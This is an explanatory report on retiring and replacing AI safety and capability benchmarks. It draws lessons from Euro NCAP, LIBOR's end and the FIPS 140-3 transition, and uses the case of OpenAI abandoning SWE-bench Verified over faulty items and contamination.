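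Euro NCAP marks each rating with the year of the test and doesn't convert old stars into new ones. Ratings expire after six years. The year matters because the tests change. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005. Fiat was still selling it in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it none, but the tests had changed far more than the car had.

This works because most people use the stars to choose between cars on sale at the same time. No EU law requires a minimum number of stars, so a revision cannot make a car illegal. The EU did have to convert its emissions limits, because fines depended on them. A hospital choosing among current AI agents could likewise manage with dated, expiring scores. But an insurer that tracks risk from year to year needs a way to convert between old and new scores, as does a regulation with a fixed threshold.

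Expiry has its own drawback. A buyer comparing four stars from 2026 with five from 2021 may choose the product with the older rating, although the newer test was harder. Putting the year next to the stars helps only people who know that the tests change.

### The burden on small firms and control of the pass mark

Frequent revision costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If each revision cost a company $50,000 in testing, repairs and paperwork, four revisions a year, the pace of AIUC-1, would cost $200,000. That is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million and 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. Large companies might welcome a schedule that drives out smaller competitors.

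Much of this cost comes from new requirements rather than new prompts. A developer has nothing new to build if MLCommons replaces 500 worn-out prompts with 500 of the same kind and difficulty, but may need new safeguards if MLCommons adds tests of agents that make payments. A maintainer can therefore replace prompts whenever measurements show that they have worn out, but save changes in coverage for a fixed date each year and announce them in advance. Short tests would also help, because Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, chosen according to a model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the score on several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%.

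The worry about control is harder to answer. Whoever revises a test can make it easier or harder through the choice of prompts, reference systems or formula, and call the result routine maintenance. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA helped write AILuminate, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included in the first results. This does not show that anyone influenced a grade, but outsiders cannot easily check because the official prompts are secret.

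*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI evaluation needs the results for each item, not just total scores. Publishing item results for a private test still in use could help developers prepare for it. A maintainer could instead publish prompts after retiring them, together with every system's answers, so that outsiders could check whether the retired prompts had stopped working. The maintainer could also announce the reference systems and the conversion formula before anyone sees the new scores, and let the insurer or regulator that relies on the test set the pass mark.

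Leaving a test unchanged does not keep the effective pass mark constant either. With the 2001 gap between test and road emissions, a limit of 95 grams on the NEDC would have allowed about 103 grams on the road. With the 2017 gap, it allowed 132. The limit had in effect loosened by about 29 grams without a vote or any change to the number in the law.

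## Retiring a test and moving its users to another

Retiring a test means formally withdrawing it from use in current decisions. A test's author can also repair a failing test, replace it or keep it for a narrower purpose. The best choice depends on what has gone wrong and what users would do without the test.

### Keep, repair, replace or withdraw

A test's author can keep a saturated but valid behaviour test as a cheap minimum requirement. A rule-out test can also stay useful after the most capable models succeed at it, because a small model that still fails the tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability. People may read a pass as more than a minimum, so the author should narrow the claim on the certificate, for example from "safe with customers" to "refuses simple requests for help with fraud".

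Repairing a test makes sense when only some of its items are faulty. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in only 6.5% of questions overall. Correcting or dropping the virology questions would be much quicker than writing a new benchmark.

It is better for a test's author to repair it than for each user to make its own repairs. For its September 2026 card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reported scores on the corrected version. The corrections were probably sensible, and Anthropic labelled them clearly. But the corrected version is internal, so rivals' scores on the public version can't be compared with Anthropic's.

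A test needs to be replaced when it covers the wrong thing. Version 1.0 of the hypothetical behaviour test consists of 1,000 written requests, and no correction to them would show whether an agent issues fraudulent refunds.

Withdrawing a test with no successor is most justified when its scores mislead people into taking more risk. A hospital whose agent scored 98% might let it issue refunds without an employee's approval, which the hospital might require if it had no score. If the test is no longer valid, the hospital is safer without the score. But after the withdrawal, users may stop testing altogether or keep using the old test informally, as many investors kept using credit ratings after US regulators removed them from their rules.

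### When a weak test is safer than an unproven one

Suppose 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, and each unsafe one costs an insurer $100,000 a year in claims. The insurer knows from recent claims that 8 of the unsafe systems and 4 of the safe ones fail its old test. It thinks a new test is equally likely to be very good or useless.

| Test | Systems that pass | Unsafe systems among them | Break-even price per customer |
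|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 88 | 12 (13.6%) | $13,600 |
| New test, if it is good | 76 | 4 (5.3%) | $5,300 |
| New test, if it is useless | 76 | About 15 (20%) | $20,000 |

The new test is slightly better on average, with about 12.6% of the systems that pass it being unsafe. But if the insurer switched, charged $12,600 and then found that the new test was useless, it would lose about $560,000 in a year. With the old test it can set the right price immediately. A small insurer could reasonably keep the old test for another year and run the new one alongside it.

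This argument holds only if someone has recently measured the old test's accuracy, which may not have happened even if the test is familiar. Builders in England knew of Class 0, the fire class for cladding, but few knew how badly it predicted fires. If nobody has compared version 1.0's scores with incidents, the insurer doesn't know how accurate either test is, and the new one at least covers what agents now do.

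### A procedure for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure that a benchmark's author, a government agency or an industry group could use. They list seven possible reasons to retire a benchmark:

- The top systems score near the ceiling.
- Test items have leaked into training data.
- The items are unbalanced. For example, if 95% of the cases in a fraud test are innocent, a model that never detects fraud scores 95%.
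- The answer key contains many errors.
- The task no longer matters.
- The test makes assumptions that are no longer true.
- The meaning of words or labels in the test has changed.

They intend these as flexible guidance, which would develop through precedent like case law.

The procedure starts with an assessor regularly reviewing scores, published criticism and user feedback. The assessor can then retire all or part of the benchmark. Leaked items or a few wrong answers may justify a partial retirement, in which the author fixes the test and releases a new version. If the task is irrelevant, the assessor usually has to retire the whole benchmark.

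Next, the assessor publishes a report with the evidence, the versions affected, the dates, any alternative tests and advice on how to interpret old results. Researchers and courts could still get permission to use the retired test. Finally, the assessor announces the decision where the test first appeared, marks the test as retired in catalogues and contacts important users directly. If an outside body decides to retire the test, the test's author can appeal to a review board that includes independent experts, and can propose repairing the test instead.

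Outside bodies need this power because a test's authors sometimes stop responding. In one of the paper's scenarios, a university group that wrote a test of whether models can help synthesise controlled chemicals has run out of money and does not reply to a safety institute's request. The institute waits for a set period, then writes the report itself. In another scenario, the institute retires a test urgently, the group appeals and fixes the test, and the institute directs users to the new version.

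San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of retired benchmarks for dangerous abilities. Companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their documents after a test was added to the list. They base this role on Articles 15(2) and 51(3) of the AI Act, but those articles cover encouraging and supplementing benchmarks, and neither clearly lets the Office forbid one. A list could be effective even without that power, because a developer would struggle to argue that a test on it was state of the art.

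The paper also suggests that regulators could block access to models tested on retired benchmarks. Applied strictly, this rule would punish a developer for publishing an old score next to a new one to help buyers compare. A narrower rule could forbid using the old score as evidence of safety.

### What the procedure leaves open

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so two officials could disagree about whether the same scores show that the test is saturated. A numerical trigger, such as the one in the model clauses for the invented documents, would settle more cases in advance.

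They also do not explain what happens to existing contracts. If the AI Office listed version 1.0 as retired, the invented hospital tender would still require it until 2030, unless the tender allowed a change.

It is also unclear whether a test still counts while its retirement is being appealed. A developer whose agent scores 98% on the old version and 81% on the new one could use an appeal to gain time. To prevent this, the retirement could go ahead on the announced date unless the reviewers found a serious error before then.

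The paper includes a partly fictional report that retires much of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software. The report announces the retirement in May 2025, makes it effective in November and recommends a filtered version, SWE-bench Verified, instead. In reality, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified three months after the retirement's effective date.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

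OpenAI itself had created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500. For each problem, a model gets a description of a software fault and has to fix the code. It passes if its revised code passes automatic checks that the model cannot see.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for giving up its own benchmark. One came from an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a check that required details missing from the problem's description, such as a particular name for a new function.

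The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge.

The audit implies that 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%. In June, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, so it must have passed about 60 or more of the 82. The model may have guessed or remembered what the checks required, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict in judging problems faulty. Anthropic screens its results for memorised answers, but a score this high is still hard to interpret.

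### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, until better tests were available. A day later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, criticised the replacement too. Someone who had audited the whole test later replied that 15% to 24% of its problems were unsolvable and that its maintainers had not answered a message about this.

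In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty. It retracted its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, and this time did not name a successor.

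Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. It found that some models had copied the answers from a project's records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the change raised OpenAI's Codex from 65 points to 76, which put it above one version of Anthropic's Claude Code. A buyer who used the index to choose a supplier in May might have chosen a different one in July.

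### Whether other organisations stopped

Anthropic reported SWE-bench Verified results in its June card and still had a section on the test in its July card for Claude Opus 5. It dropped the test from its September card for Mythos 5.1, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. The September card still included a SWE-bench Pro score, nearly two months after OpenAI had also withdrawn support for that test.

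Epoch AI added the label "Flawed" to its page *SWE-bench Verified* but kept the scores and a dated record of changes to its method. Researchers can still use the page to study past progress, and new readers see the warning immediately.

Anthropic was more predictable with GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. In June it announced that the test was saturated and that it planned to stop reporting results, and the July card has no section on the test. Such advance notice would be even more useful to an insurer that had based a discount on a score.

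### What carries over to safety tests

SWE-bench measures coding ability, and no insurer or regulator appears to have required a particular score on it, so OpenAI could stop using it in a day. If a law had required the test, companies would have had to keep submitting scores that the test's creator considered meaningless.

A safety test could easily have the same faults. If a rule-out test rejects correct solutions, it makes a dangerous model look less capable than it is, which is falsely reassuring. Coding scores already matter for safety, because OpenAI uses progress in autonomous software engineering as evidence under its policy on severe risks.

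The failure of SWE-bench Pro also shows why a successor test needs an audit before anyone recommends it. Auditing a few hundred items may take weeks, but that is less time than it takes to move all the users to a flawed test and then move them again.

A safety test can also stop being valid when there is no other test to replace it. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. A contract that required a pass or a fail would not cover an inconclusive result.

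### The end of LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another without collateral. A panel of banks submitted figures each day, and an administrator published averages for several currencies and loan lengths. A company might borrow at "three-month LIBOR plus 2%" and pay 5% when LIBOR was 3%.

Banks eventually made so few of these loans that many submissions were guesses, and some bankers submitted false figures to make money. The US Federal Reserve convened a group of financial firms, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, to find a replacement. The committee's closing report explains that repair could not work because better supervision could reduce manipulation but could not create the missing loans (ARRC (2023)).

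In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced that the regulator would stop persuading or compelling banks to submit figures for LIBOR after 2021. Markets Media reports that many people thought removing LIBOR was impossible. An estimated $400 trillion of contracts had once used it, according to the FCA's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). Most of these were derivatives, in which two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, so the amount at risk was much smaller.

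People kept signing new LIBOR contracts after the announcement. ABA Banking Journal's *ARRC* (2021) reports that the volume based on US dollar LIBOR rose from $199 trillion in 2016 to $223 trillion by March 2021. A bank that used LIBOR in 2019 could still trade easily with everyone else who used it. US regulators told banks to stop writing new contracts on it by the end of 2021.

### Contracts with no workable fallback

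Many contracts had a fallback for when LIBOR was temporarily unavailable, but not for when it ended permanently. Some bonds would have used the last published rate until they matured, turning a variable interest rate into a fixed one.

Derivatives firms mostly solved this with a shared amendment. Signing it changed a firm's existing contracts with every other signatory, so firms didn't have to negotiate thousands of separate changes. Lenders and companies instead renegotiated their loans, and the US syndicated loan market finished switching only after numerous amendments in 2023 (ARRC, 2023).

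Bonds were harder to change because some required the consent of every investor. Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022 for contracts like these. According to Treliant, a consultancy, the Federal Reserve's final rule of December 2022 replaced LIBOR in contracts under US law that had no clear fallback. The replacement was SOFR, a rate based on a large market in overnight loans secured by US government bonds. The act also protected people from lawsuits over switching to the new rate.

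SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because secured loans are safer. The rule therefore added a fixed amount based on the past difference between the rates, about 0.26 percentage points for three-month LIBOR. On a $10 million loan, this kept the lender from losing about $26,000 a year.

### A temporary rate for old contracts

Some contracts outside the reach of US law still needed a LIBOR figure. For these, the FCA required the administrator to keep publishing certain "synthetic" rates, calculated with a formula instead of by asking banks. The dollar formula was a forward-looking version of SOFR plus the fixed adjustment, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*. The FCA declared that these rates no longer represented the market, banned their use in new contracts and set dates for ending them.

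| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2021 | The bank panels for sterling, euro, yen and Swiss franc LIBOR |
| End of 2022 | Synthetic yen LIBOR |
| 30 June 2023 | The US dollar panel |
| 28 March 2024 | The last synthetic sterling rate |
| 30 September 2024 | The last synthetic dollar rates, and LIBOR as a whole |

The synthetic rate let old contracts keep working without amendment, but it also gave some parties a reason to put off amending them, so the end dates mattered.

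A safety test's author could similarly let an auditor run an agent on version 2.0 and convert the result to an equivalent score on version 1.0, for use only in contracts that already name version 1.0. The parties to the invented tender would have to agree to accept a converted score, because the tender refers to a particular set of requests and not, as a LIBOR contract did, to a published number. The conversion would also be unreliable if version 1.0 was already saturated when the auditor compared the two versions.

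The choice of successor caused trouble here too. Some lenders preferred rates that, like LIBOR, rise when banks look riskier. The day after LIBOR ended, British regulators warned against using these rates, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Warn Against Use of Credit Sensitive Rates* (2024).

LIBOR's retirement took more than seven years and succeeded largely because regulators could control the administrator and legislators could change private contracts. The author of an AI test can do neither. regreport.info's *Group that issued alternative to LIBOR* (2023) lists the committee's main advice, which is to regularly review the rates a firm uses and to put fallback terms in every contract. Such advice is much easier to follow before a test fails.

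### How the US replaced FIPS 140-2

US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with validated cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts it. Independent laboratories test each module against a federal standard, and the government issues a certificate. In March 2019, the government approved FIPS 140-3 as the successor to the existing standard, FIPS 140-2.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* sets out the change:

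| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
| 22 September 2020 | The validation programme accepts modules under the new standard |
| 22 September 2021 | It stops accepting most new modules under the old one |
| 1 April 2022 | A limited extension ends for vendors that had hired a laboratory by June 2021 |
| 21 September 2026 | The last FIPS 140-2 certificates lose their active status |

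Old certificates remained active for five years or until September 2026, whichever came first. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* confirms that the last of them moved to a "Historical List" on schedule. Agencies can still buy and use the modules they cover for existing systems, but Corsec's *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3* quotes the validation programme's advice that these modules "should not be included by Federal Agencies in new procurements".

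Separating new purchases from existing uses means an agency doesn't have to replace working equipment immediately. It also leaves room for argument about whether a hundred laptops added to an old network count as part of the existing system.

Testing capacity was already a problem in 2020, when the programme had a significant backlog, as NIST acknowledged in *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST also warned buyers to expect a limited choice of FIPS 140-3 modules for several years. On 28 November 2026, two months after the deadline, some modules were still in laboratory testing for the new standard, according to NIST's *IUT List*.

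The government could allow a long transition because the new standard made few major technical changes, so an old certificate was still reasonable evidence of security. A certificate from a contaminated AI test may already be almost worthless when the test's author announces its retirement, in which case a transition of six years, or even one, would be far too long.

### A timetable for version 1.0

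In the invented example, version 1.0 reaches its review trigger in September 2026, and version 2.0 comes out in December. Auditors have issued 12-month certificates to 200 agents that passed version 1.0, and the four documents contain the model clauses for changing a test.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Publish the evidence and the planned dates, and contact known users | University group |
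| 15 October | Send any objections to an independent panel | Developers and users |
| 14 November | Decide on objections, and separately publish the regulator's finding | Panel and regulator |
| 15 December | Release version 2.0, and start showing both scores on new certificates | University group and auditors |
| 13 January 2027 | Name the hospital's replacement test and pass mark | Hospital |
| 15 January | Renew the insurance policy, using new test results | Insurer |
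| 15 March | Stop issuing certificates for version 1.0 | Auditors |
| 13 July | Make all remaining version 1.0 certificates historical | Auditors |

The university group announces the retirement because it knows the test best. If it fails to do this, the regulator or an industry body should have the right to announce the retirement instead. The panel should include people who do not sell or take the test.

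Both versions run together for three months. This gives users time to see how several agents score on version 2.0, but gives developers little time to collect more certificates from the easier version 1.0. From 15 December, nobody should name version 1.0 in a new contract. The group can write this rule into the test's licence, since the growth in LIBOR contracts after 2017 suggests that an announcement alone may not be enough.

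A certificate from November 2026 would normally last until November 2027, but under this timetable it becomes historical in July. The developer may complain that it paid for 12 months, so the certificate should state from the start that it can end early if the test is retired, as the FIPS 140-2 certificates did. A historical certificate would remain a true record of what the agent scored, but it could not support a new purchase or discount.

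The insurance policy keeps its discount until renewal in January. The insurer should not refuse a claim just because a certificate became historical, since the customer did not fail a test. A policy that requires "a valid certificate" needs a sentence stating that a historical certificate is not by itself grounds for refusing a claim.

The auditors may not be able to test all 200 agents in time. If they can test 25 a month, they will finish about 175 between December and July. They should start with agents that can move money or change medical records. The remaining developers could get a short extension if they had booked a test by 15 March, much as the cryptography programme gave extra time only to vendors that had already hired a laboratory.

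### If version 2.0 is not ready

If version 2.0 is delayed from December to May, users will ask to keep version 1.0 until then. Extending it automatically would reward delay, so version 1.0's end dates should stay the same unless the panel publishes a reason to move them. The panel should be able to move them only once, by no more than 90 days.

In the meantime, auditors can use a rougher substitute, such as the 200 new requests suggested earlier for the insurer. The hospital can lower the amount that an agent may refund without human approval. The insurer can remove the discount at renewal and price the agent as untested.

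For a rule-out test, the safest assumption is that the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, so it applies the safeguards anyway. NIST similarly treats data encrypted with an unvalidated cryptographic module as unencrypted.

Under a strict default, the hospital might have to turn off a service that patients use if no supplier had a valid test result. It could instead keep existing agents running, with an employee checking each payment, and refuse new orders until a test was available.

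### Signs that a retirement is failing

The university group can look for trouble every month after the announcement:

- **New documents still name the old test.** If 15 of the 40 contracts signed in early 2027 require version 1.0, the group has probably not reached the people who draft them.
- **The end date keeps moving.** Class 0 outlasted its expected end in this way. A second extension should need approval from somebody outside the original decision.
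- **The testing queue is longer than the time left.** With 100 agents waiting, 25 tests a month and two months to go, half of them will miss the deadline.
- **Companies publish only their old scores.** A developer that advertises 98% on version 1.0 in May 2027 may be hiding a much lower score on version 2.0.
- **Buyers stop asking for any test.** The number of contracts that name version 1.0 would fall in this case too, so the group has to count how many name a replacement.
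- **Historical certificates support new purchases.** A hospital might describe a new agent as an upgrade to an existing one to avoid a fresh test.
- **The successor has serious faults.** If an audit finds that 30% of version 2.0's items are broken, the group should say so at once and use the temporary measures again. Sending users back to version 1.0 would restore a test that the group already knows has failed.
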